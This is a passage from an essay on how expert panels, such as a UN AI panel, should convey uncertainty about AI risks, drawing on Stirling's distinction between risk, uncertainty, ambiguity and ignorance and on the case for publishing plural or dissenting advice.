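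Stirling distinguishes four kinds of incomplete knowledge. With *risk*, experts know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. With *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. With *ambiguity*, they disagree about what the outcomes are or which matter. With *ignorance*, they may not have thought of the outcome at all. A single probability suits only risk. A loss of control over AI involves the other three, because nobody has a reliable probability for it, experts define control differently, and a much more capable system might do something nobody foresaw.

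He also thinks that a single answer is easier to exploit than several. Politicians who want cover for a decision can press a panel to produce the answer they prefer, and then say the science left them no choice. If a panel publishes several defensible answers, a minister can still pick the convenient one, but has to explain why and remains responsible for the choice.

The objection about outliers is harder to answer, because somebody giving plural advice must still decide which interpretations are reasonable enough to include. A panel could require dissenters to cite evidence, state their assumptions and find a few colleagues who agree. It could also report how many members hold each view, although Koehler's study suggests that some readers would still be misled.

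Publishing dissent need not prevent action either. The Bank of England publishes how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee voted on interest rates. Members often disagree, sometimes by five votes to four, and banks still follow the decision. But the committee has to make a decision at every meeting, and the UN AI Panel does not. If the panel is split and makes no decision, the matter is left to governments, which may also be split.

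Stirling's argument is also most convincing for a single country, where voters and journalists can ask a minister to justify a choice. Nobody can hold 193 governments to account in this way. If the United States and China each chose the interpretation that suited its own companies, both could defend their choices at home and still fail to agree on how to test a dangerous model. To agree on that, they would need to accept some of the same facts, though not the same estimate of the risk.
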